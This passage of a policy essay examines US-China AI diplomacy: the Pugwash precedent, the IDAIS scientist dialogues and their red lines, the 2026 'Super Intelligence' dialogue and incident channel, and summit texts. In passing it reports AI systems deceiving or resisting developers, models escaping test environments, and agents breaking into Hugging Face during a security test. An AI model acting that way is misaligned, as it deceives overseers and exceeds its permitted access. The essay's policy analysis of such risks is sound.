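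Whether to hide participants' names is a separate and harder choice. Anonymity protects participants from political attacks at home and keeps one controversial participant from damaging the others' reputations. It hides them only from the public, since organisers cannot realistically keep the list from governments. It also reduces credibility, because a warning from unnamed experts is easy to ignore, and the experts get no credit for it. Guest and colleagues suggest naming only those who benefit from being named and acknowledging that others stayed anonymous. This works badly if all the anonymous participants come from the same country, because readers will notice.

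Organisers can also let people attend without endorsing the resulting statement. At the Shanghai dialogue in 2025, the host laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, took part openly but is not listed as a signatory. This approach lets someone in his position join the discussion without having to defend every sentence in the statement.

### The Pugwash Conferences

The Pugwash Conferences are the main historical test of whether such meetings work. In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto asking scientists to meet and assess the dangers of nuclear weapons. Two years later, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia, Canada. Seven were American, three were Soviet and one was Chinese. The series continued through the Cold War and still exists.

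The organisers invited people as individuals and kept the discussions private, which they considered essential. In practice, the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans did to theirs. These ties made them less free to speak but more likely to be heard at home.

Guest and colleagues cite the historian Paul Rubinson's view that Pugwash contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, and to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. During the test-ban talks, governments could not agree on how to detect underground tests, because the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", which would need fewer inspectors. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,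 wrote to President Kennedy offering to accept three of them.

An idea from a conference had reached a head of government within three months. But the two sides still disagreed about the number of inspections, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests or include the black boxes, the idea that is easiest to trace from Pugwash into official talks.

American scientists spent years persuading Soviet colleagues that missile defence systems would provoke the other side into building more missiles. Soviet leaders rejected this argument at first and later accepted limits on the systems, but American officials had also been making the argument to them directly since 1967.

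The main reason to doubt how much Pugwash achieved is that its private channels overlapped with official ones. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had attended the conferences, so nobody can say how much his advice owed to them. The governments also had their own strong reasons to reach agreement after the Cuban missile crisis and years of public protest over radioactive fallout. Pugwash probably helped Soviet scientists understand American arguments and gave them a reason to raise those arguments at home, but it is less likely that either treaty would have failed without it.

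A poor choice of funder also did the conferences serious harm. Cyrus Eaton, a rich industrialist, paid for the first meeting and hosted it in the area he came from. Many Americans thought he favoured communism, and in 1960 he accepted the Soviet Union's Lenin Peace Prize. According to Rubinson, his funding damaged Pugwash's credibility in the United States. In 1961 the staff of a Senate subcommittee published an analysis treating the conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda, and some of the scientists found that their association with Pugwash reduced their influence. President Johnson's administration avoided Pugwash because it feared being attacked for dealing with communist stooges, though in 1967 it used a French Pugwash member's contacts to pass messages to North Vietnam.

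Other critics thought Pugwash too anti-communist. The historian Gordon Barrett writes that groups on both sides ignored its ideas for opposite reasons, so its fairness did not stop people from seeing it as biased. China took little part for most of the Cold War, so the evidence from Pugwash is about Americans and Soviets and applies to Americans and Chinese only by analogy.

An AI dialogue would face a similar problem if it took money from a leading AI company or from a foundation known for hostility to China. Guest and colleagues recommend funders that are not strongly associated with a political party or with a hard or soft line on the other country. It would also be sensible to have several funders and publish their names, since opponents will find out anyway.

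### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Supporters of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) like to compare them with Pugwash. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* does so in Noema, the magazine of the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted one of the dialogues. Four scientists started the series: Bengio; Andrew Yao, a fellow Turing Award winner and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing; Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley; and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, runs the meetings with a different partner each time.

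| Dialogue | Dates and venue | Partners | Subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Regulation and research to prevent uncontrolled development |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace | Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines |
| Venice | 5–8 September 2024, Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | AI safety as a global public good |
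| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* publicly lists 19 signatories for the first statement, four of them at Chinese institutions, and 32 for the Shanghai statement, about half of them Chinese. The Shanghai signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate; Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister; and employees of companies such as Anthropic and the Chinese developer Stepfun. Of the 32, 21 had signed an earlier statement. Six people signed all four statements from 2023 to 2025, though two of them, Heide and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, were organisers.

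The statement from the first dialogue, reproduced in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), came out the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The signatories wanted governments to register all models above a certain capability, including copies of open models, to monitor large data centres and to require independent audits. They also asked for red lines that would force the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed them. They said developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and governments should fund independent safety research in the same proportion.

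In Beijing the signatories wrote the red lines down. According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), no AI system should

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm;
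- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The scientists proposed to enforce the list through trade. A country's companies would have access to world markets only if an international audit found that the country's regulations met a common standard. On the second day the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) reports that officials "expressed enthusiasm", but FAR.AI was a host of the event, and expressing enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

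The Venice statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), dealt more with institutions. It asked states to agree on emergency plans for severe AI incidents and to require a safety case, a quantitative argument that a system is safe, before a developer deploys a model above certain thresholds. It also called for international funds for verification research, so that states could check each other's claims. Futurism complained that the statement explained at length what to do but was vague about the risks. This is partly fair, although the statement referred readers back to the Beijing list.

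By the time of the Shanghai dialogue, participants could cite experiments in which AI systems had deceived or resisted their developers. They called for safety checks before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate the verification. They again met senior Chinese officials and company executives. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*, a Chinese news report, confirms that Hinton signed the statement with more than 20 others.

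The London statement was about people who misuse AI, which is an easier subject for rivals. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the central warning that within a year criminals and terrorists with minimal skills would have some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants that. The full text, published in both languages by the institute Zhang founded (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), gives the two countries a particular responsibility for coordination. The signatories asked governments and developers to set thresholds that trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write them into a legal agreement because voluntary commitments were not enough. They also asked for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material.

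The organisers have only partly followed the usual advice to meet on neutral ground. Venice and the two British venues suited a mixed group, but two of the five dialogues took place in China. Holding them there let the scientists meet senior Chinese officials, which would have been hard to arrange from Geneva or Singapore. A critic in Washington could reasonably ask why no dialogue has been held in the United States, although visa problems would be one answer.

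### What can be traced to the dialogues

Several later policies resemble parts of the statements. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the statements influenced those policies, because the signatories were often expressing ideas that others already had.

Red lines are the best example of the dialogues' influence. The World Economic Forum (2025) proposed limits on self-replication, breaking into computer systems and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction, and acknowledged that the dialogues had explored a similar concept in Beijing. This is good evidence that the list spread beyond the dialogues, but only to an article, and no government has adopted it as law.

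Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Beijing red lines in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu was the only mainland Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Seoul commitments. The dialogue may have made him more willing to sign, or he may already have cared about safety and accepted both invitations. An interview with him, or the correspondence between Zhipu and the British organisers, could show which.

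A Chinese framework of company commitments came out on 26 July 2025, the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended. Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, reports that the government-affiliated research institute CAICT led its release. Two CAICT employees had just signed the Shanghai statement, and the framework has new provisions on frontier risks and international cooperation. But the dialogue cannot have produced the framework, because CAICT was building on commitments from December 2024 and such a text takes more than a day to negotiate. The people who wrote the framework may have brought its ideas to the dialogue.

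China's leaders have since begun to mention some of the same dangers. According to The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, a newer official framework names models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but the framework is only guidance. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping made his first known reference to losing control of AI. DigiChina's *Forum* cautions that he may not have meant what safety researchers mean by it, since Party theorists also use "human control" to mean preserving human judgement and power in society.

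Chinese leaders also had closer sources of advice than IDAIS. Zheng Nanning, a Chinese scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, is not among the listed signatories of the first four dialogues. That July, he warned about losing control of systems that improve themselves, according to a *Special Edition* of the newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, argues that safety experts too often assume that China shares their worries, whereas its policymakers care more about political and social stability. If he is right, the Chinese scientists who sign these statements are a poor guide to their government's views.

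The dialogues produced a list of things AI systems must never do, agreed on by senior Chinese and Western AI scientists, without needing any government. No such group had agreed on one before 2023, and this list has existed in Chinese and English since March 2024. It gives officials a starting point for working out what experts in both countries could accept. After that date, even this effect is hard to credit to IDAIS alone, because the same people also meet elsewhere. For example, the steering committee of the scientific exchange in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) overlaps heavily with the dialogues' participants.

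### Harms and how to limit them

Companies worry most that technical knowledge will leak. A researcher who explains why a safety method works may have to explain how the model works, and a listener could use this to build a stronger system. That would leave less time for safety work and give more developers dangerous capabilities. Companies that fear leaks may also refuse to let their staff attend. Organisers can forbid technical specifics, choose participants who will respect the ban, and keep discussion to general concepts where possible.

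Guest and colleagues do not think the danger of leaking insights is large, because a researcher who wants to share an insight can already publish it, and one who does not is unlikely to reveal it to a rival. They also suggest leaving out people who work directly on stronger models if the dialogue does not need them. That is safe, but it excludes the people who know the most about the newest systems and have some influence over how companies build them.

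A dialogue can also worsen the rivalry it was meant to calm. Warning that AI could cause a catastrophe implies that AI will be very powerful, and some listeners remember only the power. Guest and colleagues have repeatedly seen people react to warnings by wanting their own side to build the technology faster. They advise discussing accidents, which threaten everyone, and avoiding military uses such as cyberattacks. The London dialogue did discuss cyberattacks, but by criminals and terrorists, whom both governments oppose.

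Outside events can quickly undo the work of unofficial dialogues. In September 2026, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held unofficial talks with American counterparts before a meeting between Trump and Xi, according to the Financial Times (Olcott, Leahy et al., 2026). Participants on both sides were worried about powerful AI systems escaping control. Then Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in which he urged American laboratories to slow down but also argued for preserving the American lead, partly by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, whose institute had taken part in the talks, said that Chinese experts were disappointed and that the link to national security made cooperation harder. The facilitator could have done nothing about this, except perhaps warn participants early on to expect something like it.

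Participants may lose standing at home, as some Pugwash scientists did. A varied guest list gives them some protection, but they should also have a short public explanation ready for why they attended. The best explanation is probably that the United States and the Soviet Union discussed nuclear accidents for decades while remaining rivals.

Finally, private citizens can seem to be conducting foreign policy. An American law of 1799 forbids citizens to negotiate without authority with a foreign government that is in a dispute with the United States. No one has ever been convicted under it, but an accusation alone would be damaging. The facilitator should make clear at the start that everyone represents only themselves, and should steer the conversation away from general relations between the countries. Meetings with foreign officials, like those in Beijing and Shanghai, need more care. Scientists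 can present their findings there, but they should not discuss what their own government might offer, and they would be wise to tell that government about the meeting beforehand.

### A better test of the advice

Nearly all of this advice is based on analogies with violent conflicts or nuclear weapons and on the memories of practitioners, who tend to remember the dialogues that went well. The advice may still be right, but nobody has compared dialogues that followed it with dialogues that did not.

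Organisers could fairly easily compare experts who attend a dialogue with similar experts who do not. They will choose the most eminent participants themselves, but they often have more good candidates than places for the last ten seats. They could fill those seats by lottery and, a year later, ask everyone in the draw, invited or not, the same questions, such as whether they had since worked with or consulted anyone from the rival country.

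Suppose that 20% of those who stayed at home had done so, and 50% of those who attended. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. With 0.2 and 0.5 the answer is 36, so four dialogues with ten such seats each would be enough. If attending raised the share only from 20% to 30%, the organisers would need 290 people in each group, or 29 dialogues, which is out of reach for one series. Organisers would therefore have to pool their results, and agree on the questions first.

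A lottery can measure contacts and opinions, but not whether one well-placed adviser changed a policy. To find that out, an independent researcher could ask participants before each dialogue what their institutions were planning, seal the answers, and later look for decisions that departed from those plans. The researcher would then need to identify who carried the idea from the meeting to the people who decided. Historians could trace this for the black boxes of 1962 only because the letters survived, so organisers of AI dialogues should start keeping private records now, with an agreed date for opening them.

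## Official talks between rival governments

Experts can recommend an emergency line between Washington and Beijing, but only the two governments can set one up and run it. The United States and China have tried twice to start regular official talks on AI. The first attempt ended after one meeting in 2024. The second began in September 2026 and already has a named leader on each side and a promise to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

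### One meeting in Geneva

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed at a summit in California in November 2023 that their governments would discuss AI. The delegations, neither of which included a minister, met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical technology, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led a group that included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet.

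The Americans wanted to explain how they were managing the risks of AI and to raise China's misuse of the technology. They had told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate over their restrictions on technology exports. The Chinese delegation objected to those restrictions and wanted the UN to be the main forum for governing AI. Each side issued its own account of the meeting, and neither announced a second one.

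The governments have not explained why no series followed, but some of the reasons are easy to guess. The delegations left without setting a date, so arranging the next round would have taken political effort. In July 2024 China suspended separate talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan, which made it a poor time to propose new talks. The United States then held an election, and a new administration took office.

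In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, a precedent that the Czech news site Centrum.cz (2026) mentions. The Geneva delegations may have helped prepare this agreement, but the leaders reached it at their own summit six months later and might well have done so without the Geneva talks.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

President Trump visited Xi in Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Telegraph India's *White House fact sheet on Donald Trump’s China visit highlights Iran deal* summarizes the fact sheet, covering trade, rare earths, Iran and North Korea, but doesn't mention AI. Officials were evidently discussing AI, though, because a think tank founded by officials from Trump's first term was already writing about working talks led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

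Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on Sunday 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Bessent said the next day that the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue with an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* (2026) reports that he also wanted protocols so that both sides could agree on the leading dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers.

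Trump and Xi confirmed the plan in Washington that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main promises in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), released on 25 September: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, the next exchange "by November 2026", and a communication channel for incidents.

China and the US have held at least one session of the dialogue. China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the first had taken place during that week's trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Four days later the ministry said He and Bessent would set up the dialogue and promised another session before the end of November (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Some news reports called the November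 session the first, but the White House had also written of a "next" exchange, which fits the Chinese account.

It is less clear whether a second session took place. In a New York speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state media outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 21 November the Taiwanese news site UDN (2026) reported that the governments had set the session for 27 November. Gilad Abiri (2026), a law professor writing in the Chinese outlet Caixin, still described it as upcoming on 24 November. Neither side appears to have published a readout since.

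Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific economies. The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, but does not mention the AI dialogue.

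BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), an article on a financial news site, reported that the two leaders had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase is not in the Chinese readout, and no official source seems to confirm or define it. The closest official statement is Bessent's remark on television the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Nobody has said how either country would check compliance, or whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. Until one of the governments publishes a text, "minimum guardrails" is best treated as press wording rather than a confirmed agreement.

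### Two accounts of one agreement

The governments describe what they agreed in different words, and some of the differences matter.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI) | Artificial intelligence |
| Where the dialogue sits | A new dialogue, begun at Trump's direction | Part of the existing trade consultations |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI-related incidents" |
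| Human control, after Shenzhen | Humans always take part in military decisions | AI in general stays under human control |
| Rules for other countries | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The UN should have a central role |

The name is mostly Trump's preference. He told reporters that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, but the Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording, according to World Journal (2026), a Chinese-language US newspaper.

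Researchers use "superintelligence" (SI) for AI that far exceeds human ability. Under that definition, the governments would have nothing to report through a channel for SI incidents until such systems exist. Trump clearly means all advanced AI, and the Chinese text says so, but officials who have to decide at short notice whether an incident counts will need a definition that both governments have signed.

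The leaders also differ over what the talks are for. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and not guard against each other. Trump said that the United States led by at least a year and that he was "not looking to open it up". Warnings about accidents are compatible with both positions, but joint research probably isn't.

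### What makes an incident channel last

The 2026 arrangement is better designed than the Geneva meeting. Its subject can be stated in one sentence, and its two leaders can speak for their presidents and already meet often about trade. Unlike Geneva, it had a date for the next session from the start, so if a session is delayed, journalists notice and somebody has to explain why.

The wording of the date was loose, however. "The next exchange will occur by November 2026" could mean a session between officials or a few minutes' conversation between presidents, and The Korea Times took it as a likely reference to the Shenzhen summit. The AI dialogue would benefit from a routine like that of the Agriculture Working Group, which is part of the Board of Trade that the same leaders created. The group held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry described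 the results the next day, according to News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

The incident channel is harder to judge because neither government has described how it will work. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations who said the two sides still have to settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share, and what happens if one side fails to report.

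In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. If a US-China channel for reporting AI incidents had covered only those that threaten the other country, Washington would probably have had nothing to report. If it had covered any case in which a developer loses control of a system, Washington should have called Beijing within hours, before anyone knew how far the agents had got. The broader rule would produce more false alarms, but it would be much more useful because nobody can tell at the start of an incident which countries it will reach.

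The usual model for such a channel is the hotline between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a long message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Washington and be deciphered. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to set up a direct link, which opened on 30 August. Each side wrote in its own language, and the link used teleprinters rather than telephones because written text gives each side time to translate and think.

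Operators tested the line every hour, day and night. If a link fails silently at a random moment, hourly tests detect the fault after half an hour on average, compared with six months if officials try the link only at an annual meeting.

The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier that American aircraft were flying towards the area only to investigate. Without the message, Soviet commanders could have taken the aircraft for an intervention in the war. Johnson could send it without trusting the Soviet government or giving up any advantage.

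The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further and set rules for American and Soviet warships, which had been shadowing one another at close range and had sometimes collided. The agreement told ships to keep clear of each other's formations and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing vessels. The navies exchanged information about incidents through their attachés and met every year to review complaints.

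That yearly review is the part most worth copying. The officers who attended were seamen who all wanted to avoid collisions, they argued about specific incidents, and they kept the meetings out of the news. The reviews went on after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The killing of an American officer in East Germany disrupted the 1985 meeting, but the reviews continued. The agreement also renewed itself every three years unless one side gave notice, so politicians did not have to defend it again when relations were bad.

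For AI, the equivalent would be a yearly or half-yearly meeting where the engineers and officials who handle incidents review a list of every message sent since the last meeting and every incident that should have produced a message but didn't. Sailors could usually see what the other ship had done, but a government may never learn about an accident inside a foreign laboratory. An AI review would therefore depend much more on honest reporting, at least until verification methods improve.

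### Keeping the talks apart from other disputes

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Chinese companies had been able to rent computing power abroad that they could not buy. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still met Trump and called for coordination on AI safety. On 25 November, two days before the reported date of the AI session, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

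The talks have survived one setback, and it is too early to know whether they will survive the second. China's record with other channels gives reason to worry. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. Beijing called off meetings on safety at sea in August 2022, when the Speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese leaders have often treated contact as a favour they can withdraw, whereas Soviet officers treated the reviews as a protection against accidents.

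With the AI dialogue inside the trade consultations, China can raise chip controls in the trade sessions. This may be why it accepted an AI agenda without them, although in Geneva it had used the AI meeting itself to complain about them. Another advantage is that both governments want the trade talks to continue. But if the truce collapses, the two men responsible for AI warnings will also be running the trade war, and either could be tempted to use the channel as leverage.

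It would be better to separate the channel from the political talks. Bessent and He could keep leading the talks, which may stop and start as relations between the two countries change. Duty officers in technical agencies would run the channel, under a short written agreement that it stays open when other talks are suspended. The two militaries have agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, and an AI channel could borrow some of its procedures. A leader could still order his officials not to answer, but he would have to break a specific promise to do so.

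### The case against talks

Critics fear that China will use talks to delay its rival, and Trump said in September that the Chinese "want to stop our progress". The objection is serious when one side offers a pause or a limit in exchange for talks. It is weak against an incident channel, which requires neither side to slow down, and Trump agreed to the channel while promising not to slow down. Talks could still cause delay indirectly if officials postpone domestic rules while waiting for a joint standard, so neither government should make its own safety measures depend on the outcome.

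Intelligence gathering is a harder problem. A report that a model escaped from its test environment shows a rival what the model can do, and may reveal a weakness in the laboratory's defences. If the American side is ahead, it would be giving away more. Most of the danger lies in details such as how the model escaped, though, and a first warning doesn't need to include those. It needs to state the kind of system, the networks at risk, whether the developer has contained the model, and when the next message will come. Officials can practise writing such warnings about invented incidents and have their security services check them.

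Governments may also use talks as an excuse to keep racing. When asked why they have not regulated their developers, both sides can point to the dialogue, and they can do this for years. Some evidence fits this concern. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, Trump wrote before the Washington summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. The hotline was meant to prevent a war by misunderstanding, and it did not stop the arms race. Both nuclear arsenals contained more long-range missiles ten years after it opened than before. A warning channel for AI will not end a race either, because it puts no penalty on skipping precautions.

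Former officials have mostly replied that waiting is more dangerous. Henry Kissinger, a former secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a former Pentagon official, urged Washington and Beijing in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2023 to begin discussing AI's dangers at once. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support*, published in May 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argued that Trump was right to bring China into talks because advanced AI built abroad could threaten Americans. The institute is not neutral about Trump, but its argument does not depend on trusting China, only on the fact that an American government can't regulate a laboratory in Hangzhou.

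These replies justify talking, but they don't show that the present dialogue is worth much. Its value depends on whether the two governments write down what counts as an incident, test the communication line, and hold the next session on time even if the truce has ended by then.

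## Writing the document a meeting produces

Whether the American and Chinese incident channel works will depend largely on what the two governments put in writing. Summits also depend on their texts, which officials cite afterward when they ask for a budget and critics cite when nothing happens.

### Four questions for any text

A reader can test a document by checking whether each promise states who will do what, by when, and how others will know. "Governments will strengthen their cooperation on AI safety" specifies little beyond who will act. "By 1 March, each signatory will name a public body to test frontier models, and the host will publish the list that day" specifies all four, and anyone could use the list to see which governments had missed the deadline.

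A text can pass this test without being legally binding, and a treaty full of phrases like "as appropriate" can fail it. A sentence that passes can still be worthless, such as a government's promise to publish a photograph by Friday.

The table applies the test to one sentence from each summit. I chose the sentence about safety that comes closest to a promise, which favours the drafters. The Seoul sentence comes from the ministers' statement, because the shorter text that the leaders endorsed, in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), has no deadline for any work on safety.

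| Summit | Promise | Who | What | By when | How others will know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety | 28 countries and the EU | Support of any kind or amount | No date | Not stated |
| Seoul (ministers) | Develop proposals on the thresholds at which risks become severe | 27 countries and the EU, with companies and researchers | Written proposals | Before the Paris summit | Partly: proposals would exist or not, but nobody had the job of presenting them |
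| Paris | "Keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Unclear | No date | Not stated |
| New Delhi | Recognise the development of a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools and benchmarks | 90 countries and two organisations | Nothing | No date | Not stated |

At Bletchley, governments used the strong verb "resolve" for a commitment so loose that any government funding AI safety research already met it.

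The Seoul summit produced the best text. The ministers set a date for their work on thresholds and described the severe risks they had in mind, such as a model that helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, or one that copies itself without human permission. Less than nine months later, the Paris statement did not mention thresholds. Because the ministers had set a date, readers can compare the two texts and see that they missed it. Readers can't do this for the Bletchley research network, which had no deadline.

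The Paris signatories made one more concrete promise, to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel. Both have since come about, and in February 2026 the General Assembly confirmed the panel's 40 members, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). But governments had already agreed to both at the UN in 2024, and the UN had staff and a procedure for setting them up, so the Paris text at most encouraged them.

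In the New Delhi text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), the endorsing governments "take note" of six initiatives, a phrase that does not commit them to any action. The word "voluntary" appears ten times. *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, points out that the summit created no means of enforcement.

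### What vague wording can still achieve

Even a vague text can be useful for settling terminology. Before the Bletchley summit, governments had no shared term for the most capable general-purpose models or for the dangers peculiar to them. The Bletchley Declaration defined "frontier" AI and named two sources of danger, deliberate misuse and loss of control. Six months later, ministers meeting in Seoul could list particular capabilities without first arguing over whether frontier AI was a distinct category.

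A vague text can also give officials a mandate, meaning permission from their political leaders to spend time and money on something. The clearest case began on the second day at Bletchley, when ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies backed a separate text on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Leaders of the same ten countries and the EU then adopted the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) in Seoul. Its wording is very soft, with steps that "may include" sharing information about models, and exchanging test data "where appropriate". Yet officials from the AI safety institutes held the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco that November.

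The soft wording worked there because the institutes already had staff who wanted to cooperate and needed only their leaders' approval, and because nobody had to give up anything valuable. The same wording would not have worked on an official who had other priorities, or on a company that stood to lose a market.

The remaining use is to create common knowledge, as the Bletchley text did. How much a signature tells a rival depends on who would have refused to sign. In the earlier assurance game, a developer takes a costly precaution only if it puts the chance that its rival will do the same above 0.6. Suppose that it starts at 0.4, that a rival who means to act always signs, and that a rival who does not mean to act signs with probability q. Once the rival has signed, the developer's estimate becomes

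p = 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6q)

If the text is so mild that everyone signs it, q is 1 and the estimate stays at 0.4. If only three in ten of the unwilling would sign, q is 0.3, the estimate rises to 0.69, and the developer takes the precaution. The developer does so as long as q is below about 0.44. A text is therefore reassuring only if most of those who don't intend to act would refuse to sign it, so a few conspicuous refusals can be a good sign.

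### The refusals in Paris

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, and only Britain gave reasons. A government spokesperson told the BBC that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The spokesperson said Britain agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it had followed the Trump administration.

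Britain's complaint about the text was fair. Trust and safety got one paragraph of three sentences, and one of those was praise for the earlier summits. But the complaint was a less convincing reason not to sign, since Britain could have signed and said publicly what was missing.

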